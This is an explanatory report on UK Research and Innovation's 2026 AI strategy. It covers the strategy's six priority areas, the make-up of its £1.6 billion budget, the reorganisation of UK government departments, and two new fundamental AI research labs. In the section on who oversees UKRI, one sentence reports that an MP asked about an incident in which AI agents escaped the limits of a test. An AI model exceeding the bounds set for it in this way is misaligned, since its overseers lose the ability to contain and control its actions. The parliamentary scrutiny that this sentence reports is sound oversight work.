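# The UK Research and Innovation AI strategy of 2026 and its £1.6 billion budget

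## UKRI and the origins of its AI strategy

UK Research and Innovation (UKRI) is Britain's largest public funder of research. On 19 February 2026 it published its first strategy for artificial intelligence (AI), the *UKRI AI Research and Innovation Strategic Framework*. The strategy has six priority areas, each with outcomes that UKRI wants to achieve by 2031. It has a budget of about £1.6 billion for the four financial years from April 2026 to March 2030, which makes AI UKRI's biggest single investment area in that period. Five months after publication, a new prime minister, Andy Burnham, abolished the department that oversaw UKRI, so UKRI is now carrying out the previous government's plan under new ministers.

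### How public money reaches a laboratory or a firm

UKRI was formed in 2018 and consists of nine organisations. Seven are research councils, each funding a group of disciplines. The Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC) covers engineering, physics, chemistry, mathematics and computer science, so it funds most of UKRI's research into AI methods. The Medical Research Council covers human health, the Biotechnology and Biological Sciences Research Council covers plants, animals and microbes, and the Natural Environment Research Council covers climate, oceans and the earth. The Economic and Social Research Council covers economics and the other social sciences, and the Arts and Humanities Research Council covers history, languages and philosophy. The Science and Technology Facilities Council funds particle physics and astronomy, and runs large shared machines for researchers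 in many fields.

The other two parts are Research England, which gives English universities a yearly block grant for research, and Innovate UK, which supports companies.

UKRI's work on AI extends beyond EPSRC. The Arts and Humanities Research Council, for instance, has a programme called Bridging Responsible AI Divides, whose fellows work in government departments and at the communications regulator Ofcom on AI regulation, intellectual property and public trust.

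The Treasury sets each department's budget for several years in a Spending Review. The department that oversees UKRI passes on a large part of its budget, along with ministers' broad priorities, and UKRI divides the money among its councils and joint programmes. A university team that wants to study, for example, how a medical AI system could explain its advice sends a proposal to a research council. Other researchers assess it, and a panel ranks it against other proposals. If the proposal succeeds, the council normally pays 80% of the full cost. The university finds the rest, often from its Research England grant, which Research England allocates by formula and the university can spend on research as it sees fit. Companies instead enter Innovate UK competitions and usually pay part of the project's cost themselves. Councils also fund whole institutes for years at a time, so that their scientists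 do not have to bid for every project.

Under the Haldane principle, which Parliament wrote into law in 2017, ministers set the broad direction of research funding and leave the choice of individual projects to experts.

UKRI accounted for 64% of the former science department's £15.5 billion spending in 2025-26, or just under £10 billion, according to *Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade 2025-26* (2026), an overview by the National Audit Office, the public spending watchdog. All three of the department's key audit risks that year concerned UKRI, including whether recipients had used their grants for the intended purpose.

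### From the 2019 review to the 2025 Spending Review

UKRI ran a review of AI in 2019 and 2020, and in 2021 it published *Transforming our world with AI: UKRI's role in embracing the opportunity*. UKRI said in its launch announcement that the 2026 strategy builds on the 2021 document and responds to technological advances since the review. Those large advances included the release of ChatGPT in late 2022 and the spread of AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own, which companies could hardly buy in 2021.

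The plainest change from 2021 is one of standing. By calling the 2026 text its first AI strategy, UKRI classes the earlier document as something less, closer to a statement of what it might contribute. The new strategy has a sum of money behind it that UKRI calls a record, and a year by which its outcomes fall due. UKRI has also picked technical favourites:

- explainable AI, whose reasons a person can follow
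- edge computing, which runs AI on or near the device instead of in a distant data centre
- human-in-the-loop systems, in which a person checks or corrects the machine
- agentic AI
- sustainable AI, which does less harm to the environment

It is harder to judge how far the substance has changed. UKRI gave the 2021 document a single sentence at the launch and did not report which of its aims had been met, so the announcement does not show whether the new priorities correct old failures or just follow newer technology.

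Most of the pressure for a strategy came from government plans of 2025. The first, in January, was the AI Opportunities Action Plan, which the technology investor Matt Clifford wrote for Keir Starmer's government. Its 50 recommendations cover three areas, which are foundations such as computing power, data and skills; the use of AI across public services and the economy; and the growth of British AI companies. The government turned the recommendations into commitments. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), the government department then responsible for UKRI, reported in its *AI Opportunities Action Plan* progress report (2026) that the government had met its commitments on 38 of the 50 actions by 29 January 2026. UKRI calls its strategy a key part of delivering the Action Plan.

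In June 2025 the government added an Industrial Strategy, a ten-year plan to raise investment in eight sectors of the economy, from advanced manufacturing to the creative industries. AI is part of one of these sectors, digital and technologies, and the plans for the other sectors depend on using it. UKRI adopted both ideas, and wants AI firms to grow in Britain and all eight sectors to use AI. It also aligned its strategy with a third plan, DSIT's AI for Science Strategy of November 2025, according to the OECD's *UKRI AI Strategy* (2026), an entry in the organisation's catalogue of national AI policies.

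The money came from the Spending Review, also in June 2025, which set budgets from April 2026. UKRI committed the £1.6 billion out of its share. It drew up the strategy after the sum and the government plans it was to serve were already in place. This probably explains why some of the firmest commitments in the strategy are promises to deliver plans written outside UKRI, among them the AI for Science Strategy and the government's roadmap for computing power.

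### The publication of 19 February 2026

UKRI published its AI strategy in the week of the India AI Impact Summit, the fourth in a series of international meetings on AI that began at Bletchley Park in 2023. The Deputy Prime Minister, David Lammy, led the British delegation, and his statement on the £1.6 billion tied the strategy to his message at the summit. The UK government's press release *Bold bet on AI to keep UK at forefront of science*, issued the same day as the strategy, also linked the two, describing AI that improves people's lives as a key theme of the summit.

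For all the talk of bold bets, the day brought no new money. The £1.6 billion came from the Spending Review settlement. UKRI's announcement listed three investments under the new strategy:

- up to £137 million for AI in scientific discovery
- up to £250 million for cloud computing
- £36 million for a supercomputer at Cambridge

The government had already announced all three, in November 2025, July 2025 and January 2026 respectively.

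The strategy is a web page of roughly 2,000 words. It opens with a foreword by Charlotte Deane, executive chair of EPSRC and senior responsible owner of UKRI's AI programme (the Whitehall term for the person accountable for whether a programme works). In the foreword, UKRI presents the £1.6 billion as only part of what it will spend on AI, since its councils will increasingly use AI in their ordinary programmes. Deane also accepts a duty to deploy AI safely, and lists alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), environmental impact and malicious use among the issues to take into account. UKRI then sets out its role, based on the claim that no other public body funds the whole path from skills and infrastructure to technology development.

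The six priority areas take up most of the text:

1. Under "Technology development and future foundations", UKRI will fund the mathematics, computer science and engineering beneath new AI systems and support young firms that build on them.
2. "AI transforming research" is about giving scientists in other fields the tools, data and partners to use AI, and about studying how AI changes research itself.
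3. For "Developing AI skills and talent", UKRI plans more doctoral places and fellowships, which it will design with industry, and recognised careers for specialists such as research software engineers.
4. "Accelerating innovation and adoption for economic growth and societal benefit" combines help for AI companies that want to grow with trials and demonstrations for organisations that might use their products.
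5. "Championing responsible and trustworthy AI" covers research on safety, bias and assurance, meaning evidence that a system behaves as it should, and brings regulators together with researchers and users.
6. Through "Building world-class AI-enabling data and infrastructure", UKRI will build up the AI Research Resource, the national pool of AI computing power that researchers can apply to use, along with secure and reusable datasets.

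For each of its six areas, the strategy lists a few outcomes to reach "by 2031", then a set of actions. There are 19 outcomes and 27 actions in all. Eight of the actions are in the fourth area, on companies and adoption, and no other area has more than four. The number of actions is weak evidence of where the money will go, but the strategy offers little else, because UKRI gave no budget for any of the areas.

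The outcomes are also vague. For example, UKRI promises "greater numbers" of leaders who understand both business and policy, but gives no current figure or target. The budget ends in March 2030, while the outcomes are due the year after. UKRI said a delivery plan would follow "shortly".

### Who oversees UKRI now

Rishi Sunak's government created DSIT in February 2023 to give science and technology their own seat in Cabinet, and Burnham abolished it as he appointed his first ministers. The web page of its successor, the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade (2026), went up on the evening of 20 July 2026. The government formally set out the change on 21 July, and the Cabinet Office published a fact sheet, *Machinery of Government changes* (2026), the next day. Broadly, the Department for Business and Trade took on science and innovation and changed its name. The new department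 is usually called BIST, though the Cabinet Office uses DBIST.

BIST now sponsors UKRI, meaning that it funds and oversees it. This has altered the balance inside the business department, because the old Department for Business and Trade spent £2.7 billion in 2025-26, according to the National Audit Office, and UKRI alone accounted for more than three times that. The government's reason for the merger was to support firms from early research through to growth, with closer ties to the British Business Bank, a state-owned lender and investor. UKRI had already planned to work with the bank on funding AI firms, so this part of the strategy fits the new department well.

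Fundamental research may fare less well. Chris McDonald, the science minister in BIST, told a conference of university leaders in September that Burnham wanted to put "science in the service of industry". Salmon (2026), in *Chris McDonald sets out the government's innovation priorities*, inferred from the speech that government direction over research priorities would become more prominent. McDonald named defence, reindustrialisation and public services as areas for more research. AI can serve all three, but he didn't list it separately.

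Most AI policy moved to the centre of government, including responsibility for AI strategy, the use of AI in the public sector and the AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models for dangers. A new AI Taskforce there directs the government's AI strategy. According to the Cabinet Office's *AI to power change at the heart of government* (2026), Patrick Vallance chairs the taskforce and reports directly to the prime minister, while the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, leads it and attends Cabinet. Vallance was science minister in DSIT until the change, and Narayan was already AI minister when UKRI launched its strategy.

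The ministers in charge of the three departments involved divided the responsibilities in a letter of 8 September, which appears among the papers of the Science and Technology Committee's *Machinery of government changes* (2026) session. Koopman (2026) reported in *Government admits Burnham's Whitehall shake-up leaves tech policy in limbo* that BIST kept AI growth, investment and infrastructure, along with semiconductors, quantum technology and robotics. Digital skills went to the culture department, and a few policy areas had still not been assigned to any department. Narayan serves in both BIST and the prime minister's office, and is the main formal link between the people who set AI strategy and the department that funds UKRI.

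One minister may not be able to coordinate all of this. Ball (2026), in *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance*, judged AI policy the most fragmented area after the reorganisation, and thought Burnham might have spread it too thinly for anyone to grasp. Ball was writing before the September letter, which confirmed the fragmentation. For example, in the House of Commons letter *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons committee on science, asked Narayan about an incident in which AI agents had escaped the limits of a test, and about the independence of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public research funder separate from UKRI. McDonald (2026) replied on ARIA and left the safety questions for Narayan to answer separately.

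DSIT's role throughout the strategy is now a practical difficulty for UKRI. On 3 August 2026, two weeks after the department's abolition, the version on UKRI's website still listed DSIT as a partner for the AI for Science Strategy, the AI Research Resource and a joint unit that studies how research works. Part of the £1.6 billion also pays for work that UKRI does on DSIT's behalf, and the government had warned in February that this part could change as delivery plans were settled. That work now needs a new client in Whitehall, most likely BIST, which is responsible for both science and AI infrastructure.

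## How the £1.6 billion is made up

UKRI published the figures behind the £1.6 billion on 17 December 2025, two months before the strategy. They are in UKRI's *Budget allocations for UK Research and Innovation*, a breakdown of the organisation's £38.6 billion for April 2026 to March 2030. Two lines in the breakdown have the label "Digital and Technologies: AI". One, worth £1,133 million, pays for research on government and societal priorities. The other, worth £452 million, supports innovative companies. Together they form the AI line, which UKRI puts at £1,584 million. (The two parts add up to a million more because of rounding.)

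### From councils to buckets

Until March 2026 UKRI divided most of its money among its nine organisations. UKRI's *2025-26 budget allocations for UK Research and Innovation* (2025) lists core funding of £640 million for EPSRC, £602 million for the Medical Research Council and £948 million for Innovate UK. Another £2,025 million goes to infrastructure and programmes that several councils share. There is no separate allocation for AI. Ian Chapman, UKRI's chief executive, told MPs in February 2026 that for subjects such as AI "literally every single council was putting money into a programme", and that it was hard to make out a coherent whole (Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2026).

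Since April 2026 UKRI has sorted its money by purpose instead, under headings it calls buckets. The idea came from Patrick Vallance, who was science minister at the time. George Freeman, a former science minister who sits on the committee, asked for a better word, because as a trade envoy he found buckets "really hard" to sell. The name has stuck. There are four of them, with these sums over the four years:

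1. Curiosity-driven research has £14.5 billion. Of this, £8.9 billion is the block grant to English universities, and £3.3 billion is for applicant-led research, meaning grants for questions that the researchers choose themselves.
2. Strategic government and societal priorities have £8.3 billion, mostly for research in the Industrial Strategy sectors and in other fields that ministers care about.
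3. Support for innovative companies has £7.4 billion. It includes all of Innovate UK's budget and several schemes that help universities turn research into products.
4. "Enabling and strengthening UK R&D" has £8.4 billion for doctoral training, institutes, shared equipment, international subscriptions and UKRI's own running costs.

Most research serves more than one of these purposes, but UKRI put each budget line only in the bucket where it has the biggest strategic impact, partly to make accountability simpler. Chapman (2026) explained this in *Response to CaSE letter on UKRI Funding Structures*, a reply to the Campaign for Science and Engineering (CaSE), which lobbies for research funding.

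The rule is crude in places. For example, the whole university block grant counts as curiosity-driven, although universities can spend it on applied work. Rathbone (2026), in *‘High-level mapping’ and past comparisons*, objected on CaSE's behalf that the grant is at best "non-Government directed". According to Rathbone, Vallance replied that splitting the grant between buckets would not be worth the time and effort.

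UKRI puts curiosity-driven research at 50.6% of its portfolio in 2026-27, but this excludes the fourth bucket, because UKRI says that money supports the other three in proportion. Curiosity-driven research is about 40% of the full £9.2 billion for that year.

### The AI line year by year

All the money in the AI line comes from buckets two and three. The last row of the table compares the AI line with UKRI's total budget for each year, which DSIT (2025) published in its October research spending plans.

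| £ million | 2026-27 | 2027-28 | 2028-29 | 2029-30 | Four years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bucket two: government and societal priorities | 143 | 254 | 340 | 397 | 1,133 |
| Bucket three: innovative companies | 101 | 109 | 115 | 127 | 452 |
| AI line | 244 | 363 | 455 | 524 | 1,584 |
| AI line as a share of UKRI's budget | 2.6% | 3.8% | 4.6% | 5.2% | 4.1% |

UKRI's annual AI budget grows about 2.1-fold between the first year and the last, while its total budget grows by 8%. AI still accounts for only about 4% of UKRI's planned spending over the period.

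Nearly all of the growth is in bucket two, where AI funding rises 2.8 times. In bucket three it rises by about a quarter, and AI stays close to a tenth of that bucket's funding for particular sectors. Companies' share of the AI budget therefore falls from 41% to 24%. This is a little odd, because the strategy's longest list of actions by far concerns companies and adoption. It may be partly because trials of AI in hospitals or energy networks can count as a government priority, in which case bucket two would pay for them.

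The budget is also weighted towards the later years, with 15% falling in 2026-27 and 62% in the last two years. If UKRI kept annual spending at its first-year level, the four-year total would be £976 million, so about £600 million of the £1.6 billion depends on increases planned for later years.

The slow start is probably because little of a research budget is free at any moment. UKRI said in 2025 that by the start of a financial year it has already legally committed, advertised or announced nearly all of that year's money, and that institutes usually get funding in five-year blocks. New AI programmes can expand only as older commitments run out.

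The £979 million planned for 2028 to 2030 is much less firm than the £244 million for 2026-27, because later funding is easier to move. DSIT warned that its figures were a guide and might not match actual spending. It planned to shift funds between years, and from programmes that underspent or performed poorly to those that did well. UKRI has adopted the same approach, which it calls dynamic budget management. An AI programme that performs well could gain from this.

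AI's share of bucket two rises from about 7% in 2026-27 to about 18% in 2029-30. The whole bucket is £1,924 million in the first year and £2,176 million in the last, according to Times Higher Education's *UKRI funding shake-up hands big rise to priority research areas* (2025). CaSE's *Budget allocations for UK Research and Innovation* (2025) puts AI's share of the bucket's annual budget higher, at 15% rising to 32%, but those percentages cover only the part that UKRI has assigned to Industrial Strategy sectors, which is 49% of the bucket in the first year and 58% in the last.

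CaSE was right that the share more than doubles. AI's annual budget in bucket two rises by £254 million over the period, while the bucket's total rises by £252 million, so the rest of the bucket gets no extra cash overall.

### "Biggest single investment area"

AI has the largest budget of the sectors and technologies that UKRI lists by name, at £1,584 million. Life sciences gets £1,508 million and advanced manufacturing £1,336 million. AI ranks first even though it is only one part of an Industrial Strategy sector, digital and technologies. UKRI splits that sector into several budget lines, including quantum technologies, which gets about £1.0 billion.

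AI's lead over life sciences is £76 million, or 5%. AI ranks fourth among the named areas in 2026-27 and first only from 2028-29. The lead also depends on bucket two. In bucket three, AI gets less than quantum technologies (£588 million) and less than the combined line for advanced connectivity, semiconductors and cybersecurity (£516 million).

The claim is false if "investment area" can mean any large heading in UKRI's budget. The university block grant is more than five times as large as the AI budget line, and applicant-led research is about twice as large. Institutes get £1,630 million from bucket four alone.

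The line that UKRI calls "wider priorities", which covers government aims outside the Industrial Strategy sectors, is a harder case. It has £651 million in bucket two in 2026-27 and £510 million in 2029-30, well above AI's share of the bucket in both years. An MP asked the government to itemise the line, naming climate adaptation, space, and food, animal and plant health as parts of it. The written answer to Parliament, *UK Research and Innovation* (Narayan, 2026), described it as dedicated funding in addition to the money for the sectors. Such a mixture is hardly a single area, so it does not disprove UKRI's claim.

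The OECD catalogue has a better version of the phrase, "biggest single targeted investment area". With "targeted" added, the description is accurate.

### "Record"

UKRI has not published an earlier figure that would show whether £1.6 billion is a record. It has said that the new tables can't be directly compared with its earlier budgets, because it used to divide money mainly by council and now divides it by purpose.

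CaSE objected at once, arguing that without past figures no one could tell how public investment in different kinds of research was changing. It asked UKRI to make more effort. For example, the block grant falls in 2027-28 and then partly recovers, but CaSE could not tell whether universities were losing money or UKRI was moving it to another bucket.

Chi Onwurah, the committee's chair, took up the complaint when Chapman appeared before MPs in February. Chapman first said that a comparison was not possible. When she pressed him, he said, "It is possible, of course", but added that it would take a lot of "backwards bookkeeping" because UKRI had never tagged its old grants by purpose. He compared the exercise to timing a train journey after someone had rebuilt the whole rail network, and asked MPs to judge him on transparency from then on. Onwurah replied that this let him avoid scrutiny of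 UKRI's starting point. She also suggested that a language model could sort the old grants.

Chapman told the committee that, by his rough estimate, about 50% of past spending had gone to curiosity-driven research, 25% to applied research and 25% to companies, which is close to the new split.

Chapman told the committee that he could identify grants by subject and recipient. His difficulty was deciding whether an old grant had been for curiosity, a government priority or growth. Adding up past AI grants requires only the subject. UKRI would still have to make awkward decisions, such as whether a biology project that uses machine learning counts as AI, but this looks much easier than what MPs were asking for, so UKRI could probably have checked its own claim.

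In March UKRI partly answered this with a flow diagram that traces its 2025-26 budget lines into the new buckets. UKRI's *Explanatory note* presents the diagram as indicative and repeats that a like-for-like comparison is not possible. Rathbone called the mapping "an important first step" and was pleased that UKRI had moved away from calling comparisons impossible or too difficult. He concluded that curiosity-driven research, as UKRI defines it, was safe over the period.

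The diagram does not show how much of the old budget went to AI, because the old budget lines that UKRI (2026) used are broad headings such as "strategic research" (£563 million) and "innovation" (£906 million). These lines add up to £8,648 million, £163 million less than UKRI's published budget for 2025-26. UKRI attributes the gap to a change in the timing of some block grant payments and to programmes that it does not manage directly. One such programme in 2025-26 was the AI Research Resource, which DSIT managed but UKRI counted in its total, so the diagram may leave out some of the earlier spending on AI computing.

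Another written answer provides the closest figure to a baseline. Narayan (2026), in *Department for Science, Innovation and Technology*, told Parliament on 26 January that UKRI's existing AI portfolio was worth more than £1 billion, and that the £1.6 billion for the next four years would come on top of it. He did not say how many years the portfolio covered or how UKRI had decided what to include. If its projects run for four or five years on average, UKRI would be spending £200 million to £250 million a year on them, roughly what the AI line provides in 2026-27.

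On this very rough estimate, the four-year total is probably a record because of the later years, while the first year may differ little from earlier spending. Any sum would also have been a record in a trivial sense, since UKRI had never given AI its own budget line.

### "New money"

In February, neither UKRI nor the government described the £1.6 billion as new, though readers of the launch publicity could easily have thought it was.

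The sum was already public before the launch. DSIT published UKRI's £38.6 billion allocation on 30 October 2025. The government approved UKRI's division of the money in November, according to UKRI's *Annual Report and Accounts 2025-2026* (2026), and the tables followed in December. On the day they came out, Times Higher Education reported that AI research funding would rise to almost £400 million a year by 2030, a figure that covers bucket two but not the money for companies. Narayan gave the £1.6 billion total in an answer more than three weeks before the launch.

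Some of the money is not new spending on AI. Chapman told MPs that UKRI was "aggregating all of that spend into one place", meaning the spending on AI that councils had previously run separately. Part of the £244 million for 2026-27 must therefore continue work that the councils were already paying for, but UKRI has not said how much.

The planned growth after the first year is easier to count as additional money. The annual AI budget is £280 million higher in 2029-30 than in 2026-27. UKRI's total annual budget rises by £766 million over the same period, so AI takes more than a third of the increase. Meanwhile, the Science and Technology Facilities Council faces rising costs on a nearly flat budget, as Feather (2026) reported in *An update on UKRI's funding changes*.

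### AI spending outside the line

The £1.6 billion is only part of UKRI's spending on AI because UKRI assigns each budget line to a single bucket. If a mathematician wins an applicant-led grant to study why neural networks generalise, the money comes from bucket one and is not counted in the £1.6 billion, however central the project is to AI. If the mathematician's university covers the rest of the cost from its block grant, that money also comes from bucket one.

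Funding for doctoral training and fellowships comes mostly from a £3,467 million line in bucket four called "collective talent". The same bucket has £2,069 million for general research infrastructure. The largest computing projects are also separate from the £1.6 billion. UKRI has £750 million in bucket two for the national supercomputing service at Edinburgh, and DSIT committed £1 billion of its own to the government's plan for expanding computing power.

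In an April letter to Onwurah, Vallance (2026) listed similar spending that the targeted AI programmes would build on, including institutes and international partnerships. Neither Vallance nor UKRI has given a figure for the AI work within this spending, so nobody outside UKRI can say what it spends on AI in total.

If a training scheme, institute or piece of equipment serves the aims of only one bucket, UKRI counts it in that bucket rather than in bucket four. A doctoral programme devoted to AI as a government priority could therefore be inside the AI line, while a student working on AI within a general programme would be outside it.

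For the same reason, the £1.6 billion does not correspond to the strategy's six priority areas, and dividing it by six would not show how much each area receives. The areas for skills and for data and infrastructure cover spending that UKRI mostly keeps in bucket four, and the research on AI methods in the first area overlaps with applicant-led grants in bucket one. A priority area could succeed with very little money from the AI line, or receive a large part of it and still depend on other budgets.

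### Work for the department, and the three earlier announcements

UKRI does not fully control some of the £1.6 billion, because that money pays for work on DSIT's behalf, which the UK government said in February was subject to change. DSIT had attached the same condition to UKRI's whole £38.6 billion in October, giving critical technologies as an example of such work. It did not state an amount either time, but even a small one could affect UKRI's claims about its AI spending. If BIST, which inherited DSIT's role, took back £80 million of AI work and left the other sectors alone, life sciences would overtake AI as UKRI's biggest named area.

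No published source makes clear whether the £1.6 billion includes the three investments UKRI listed at the launch. UKRI said only that it would deliver them "under" the new strategy, which could mean either. The three investments total up to £423 million, or 27% of the AI budget line. If all three are included, more than a quarter of the money had a named use before the strategy existed, and about £1.16 billion is left for everything else. If none are included, public funding for the strategy is closer to £2.0 billion.

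The £137 million for AI in scientific discovery is probably part of UKRI's £1.6 billion AI line, because it belongs to a DSIT strategy that UKRI has promised to help deliver, and UKRI does this sort of work for the department. The £250 million for cloud computing is more likely to be outside the line, because DSIT announced it as part of the computing plan, for which the department has its own £1 billion. The government also left this sum out of its version of the February announcement, though it included the other two. There is almost no evidence about the £36 million for the Cambridge supercomputer. The government announced it in January 2026, a month after UKRI published the tables, and the money could have come from the AI line, from UKRI's infrastructure budget or from the department.

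## Funding fundamental AI research

The strategy's first priority area, "Technology development and future foundations", covers the invention of new kinds of AI. None of the three investments that UKRI listed at the launch funds this work. By 2031, UKRI wants its research funding to have made Britain a global leader in five fields. It also wants British AI firms to stay in the country and algorithms to have clear routes to trials in sectors such as energy and manufacturing.

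The first major investment under the strategy came in June 2026, when the government announced up to £60 million for two university laboratories, SOFAIR and BOLD. Both are looking for alternatives to the methods behind today's large AI models.

### The five fields

UKRI named the fields without defining them, so the definitions here follow ordinary usage.

Explainable AI covers research into why a system produced a particular output, and into systems designed so that people can follow how they work. For example, if a bank's model rejects a loan application, a counterfactual explanation describes the smallest change that would have reversed the decision, such as £2,000 more in income.

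A human-in-the-loop system is designed to leave some decisions to a person. For example, an AI "co-scientist" might propose twenty hypotheses, let researchers pick which to test, and learn from their choices.

Agentic AI chooses its own steps and uses tools such as a web browser. A coding agent can read a bug report, find the fault, rewrite the code and run the tests.

With edge computing, a warehouse robot that recognises obstacles with its own processor can keep working when its connection to a data centre drops.

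The main aim of research on sustainable models is to use less energy. For example, a training method that needs half the calculations would cut the electricity bill for producing the same model.

These fields are different kinds of thing. Edge computing is about where a model runs, while sustainability is a quality any model can have to some degree, and Britain probably could not lead in sustainable models without being good at building models in general. The fields also overlap and sometimes conflict. A model small enough to run on a phone usually saves energy too, but an agent that works alone for hours is nearly the opposite of a human-in-the-loop system, unless its designers make it stop and ask for human input.

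### Why UKRI chose them

The only reason UKRI gives in the strategy for its choice is that these are areas of "UK strength and potential". At the launch, Charlotte Deane, who leads the AI programme, spoke of "bold choices in areas where the UK can genuinely lead the world", according to UKRI. UKRI did not compare UK research with American or Chinese research on either occasion, or explain why it had passed over other candidates.

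Edge computing and sustainable models suit a country with less computing power than its rivals. Agentic AI is the hardest of the choices to justify, because the largest AI companies are already competing to sell agents and can spend far more on them than UKRI can.

UKRI made a fuller case for explainable AI in August 2026, when it invited proposals under its *Next generation artificial intelligence (AI)* competition, worth up to £10 million. It argued that worries about transparency, bias and accountability had begun to hold back the use of AI in fields such as healthcare and finance, and that Britain could become an "AI maker rather than AI taker". This is a good reason to want explainable AI but a weaker reason to expect Britain to lead in it, particularly as UKRI wrote of "rapidly building" research activity, which suggests that Britain is not yet strong in the field.

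UKRI will pay up to £482,000 per project, for at most two years from February 2027. *Next generation artificial intelligence (AI)* (2026), the UK Energy Research Centre's listing of the competition, gives the total as £12.05 million. That equals the full cost of exactly 20 projects of the maximum size. UKRI would pay 80% of it, or £9.6 million.

Each proposal gets up to eight reviews from rival applicants. An algorithm assigns the reviews so that no team can improve its own ranking by marking others down. UKRI then ranks the proposals without a panel. It accepts that projects may fail, and does not expect them to produce new models or companies within two years. The competition closed on 20 October. UKRI hopes to run similar competitions on other AI topics if budgets allow. But the first projects could run until early 2029, which leaves little time to build on them before 2031.

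### From one lab to two

The two labs began as a plan for a single Fundamental AI Research Lab, which the government announced in early March 2026 with up to £40 million in funding, as reported in Capacity's *UK launches £40m ‘Moonshot’ AI lab to challenge the US and China* (2026). Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, argued that if Britain made the next breakthroughs, it could make sure "our values are baked in from the outset", according to National Technology News' *Government to launch £40m AI research lab*.

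In the competition terms, *Fundamental AI Research Lab*, UKRI asked for novel work in areas that commercial labs were not pursuing because it was too early or too risky, and otherwise left the topic open. The first major investment under the strategy was therefore not tied to the five fields. This was probably sensible, since a funder that wants surprising ideas should not specify them in advance, but it leaves the purpose of the list of fields unclear.

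UKRI ran the competition very fast. Universities had about four weeks to apply, until 31 March, and only four pages, plus a one-page work plan, to set out their vision and approach. Interviews followed in mid-April, and the grants were due to start on 1 May. In UKRI's *Equality Impact Assessment Form* (2026), EPSRC staff accepted that the timetable could disadvantage some applicants, such as those with caring responsibilities, and that they could not fully prevent this. They also recorded that EPSRC had told its "strategic framework universities" about the competition a week before publishing it, a substantial head start given the short application period.

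On 23 June the government announced two winners, BOLD and SOFAIR, instead of one. Its announcement, *UK backs new AI labs to make technology cheaper*, described this as going "further than first planned". The total rose by half to £60 million, but because two labs would share it, the most each could receive fell from £40 million to £30 million. Ntumba's *Imperial joins Oxford and UCL in BOLD* gives BOLD's share as £30 million, which leaves the same for SOFAIR.

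| | Plan of March 2026 | Award of June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Number of labs | 1 | 2 |
| Most that all labs can receive | £40 million | £60 million |
| First stage, per lab | about £8 million | about £8 million |
| Second stage, per lab | up to £32 million | up to £22 million |
| Most that each lab can receive | £40 million | £30 million |

The whole reduction falls on the second stage, which is nearly a third smaller than UKRI first offered. Funding two labs may still be better for speculative research, because nobody can tell in advance which programme will work, and two labs with different ideas spread the risk. But splitting the money works against the argument for a single lab, which was that Britain's AI researchers were too scattered and needed one large centre.

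The labs' £60 million equals 3.8% of the £1.6 billion budget, but their actual share is smaller because their funding runs for six years and the budget ends in March 2030. The labs' last two years or so of funding will depend on the next Spending Review.

Some of the money may also be less secure than it looks. EPSRC staff wrote in the assessment form that they had alerted universities after "confirmation from DSIT of their funding", which suggests that at least part of the money came from the department rather than UKRI's own budget. If so, the labs are part of the work UKRI does on DSIT's behalf, which the government had said might change. DSIT was also supposed to meet the winner at least monthly during set-up and have a place on its advisory board, but the government abolished the department four weeks after announcing the labs.

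### What SOFAIR and BOLD want to change

Nearly all large language models use the transformer, a design that researchers at Google introduced in 2017. The standard version compares every word in a passage with every other, so doubling the passage's length roughly quadruples the computation for these comparisons.

Developers train these models by backpropagation. The network makes a prediction and the training software measures the error. The software works backwards through the layers, calculates how much each of the network's billions of settings contributed to the error, and adjusts each one slightly. The computer has to store intermediate results from the layers until this backward pass is finished, which is one reason training takes so many expensive chips.

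The Science of Fundamental AI Research Lab (SOFAIR) mainly seeks new AI designs. David Barber of University College London (UCL) leads it, with partners at Cambridge, Oxford and Edinburgh. The lab aims to build open-source AI that runs on widely available hardware, perhaps including ordinary home computers. According to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers join landmark UK Initiative to build next-generation open-source AI*, the lab wants to fix three weaknesses of current systems: they reason unreliably, they are poor at recognising their own uncertainty, and their behaviour is hard to explain. Its researchers plan to redesign the architecture and training from scratch instead of adapting an existing model. They will take some ideas from neuroscience, particularly how the brain combines different kinds of thinking.

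SOFAIR is also building its own open-source model to test these ideas. The model will handle more than one kind of data, and the university calls it a "frontier" model. With at most £30 million over six years, SOFAIR is very unlikely to match the best commercial systems, but a new design that clearly beat a transformer of the same size would be a major result. Mirella Lapata, who works on language processing at the University of Edinburgh, described the lab as a chance to rethink AI "from first principles", including its architecture, data and learning principles.

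BOLD, the British Open-ended Learning and Discovery Lab, concentrates on how systems learn. ("Open-ended" learning means that a system keeps finding new problems to learn from, instead of stopping at the end of a fixed dataset.) Jakob Foerster of Oxford leads it, with partners at UCL and Imperial College London. The University of Oxford's *Oxford to host new UK AI Research Lab* sets out three strands of research:

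- "Beyond backpropagation" is a search for training methods that need less computing power, memory and energy. One known approach is to let each layer adjust itself using only nearby information, so that the computer can store less. Such methods have so far rarely matched backpropagation on large networks.
- In "human-centric learning and discovery", BOLD will train systems to work with people, for example as co-scientists.
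- "Embodied learning" is for robots and other machines that have to adapt with little data and only the computing power they carry.

BOLD is also testing a different way to organise research. A university AI group is usually one professor with some students and junior researchers, which is too few people for the largest questions. BOLD is merging five such groups into one lab with shared equipment, according to the University of Oxford's *British Open-ended Learning and Discovery Lab (BOLD) Festival launches with ambitious call*. The chipmaker NVIDIA has given the teams behind it grants, computing power and engineering support. AMD, another chipmaker, has signed a memorandum of understanding to explore similar support. BOLD plans to publish its software, trained models and the data it uses to evaluate them.

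The two programmes cover the five fields quite well, even though UKRI did not require them to. BOLD's strands correspond to sustainable models, human-in-the-loop systems and edge computing, and SOFAIR is working on explainability. Agentic AI gets the least attention, though it is among the specialities of SOFAIR's member groups.

### The assessment that decides most of the money

Only about £16 million of the £60 million was committed at the start. Under the March terms, a lab's first £8 million consists of up to £6 million for 18 months of research and about £1.9 million for doctoral students. About six months in, the lab submits a full proposal for a further five years, and an expert panel is expected to interview the lab's leaders.

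EPSRC split the process into two rounds so that it could start quickly. The first round tested whether applicants had a vision and could run a large programme, and the second is meant to examine partnerships and responsible research more closely. EPSRC timed the decision so that staff would have at least six months' notice if the money stopped, and the students will keep their funding either way.

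In June UKRI said the assessment would take place in autumn 2026. It does not appear to have announced a result by early December, which is consistent with the March terms, as they promised a decision only by about the start of February 2027.

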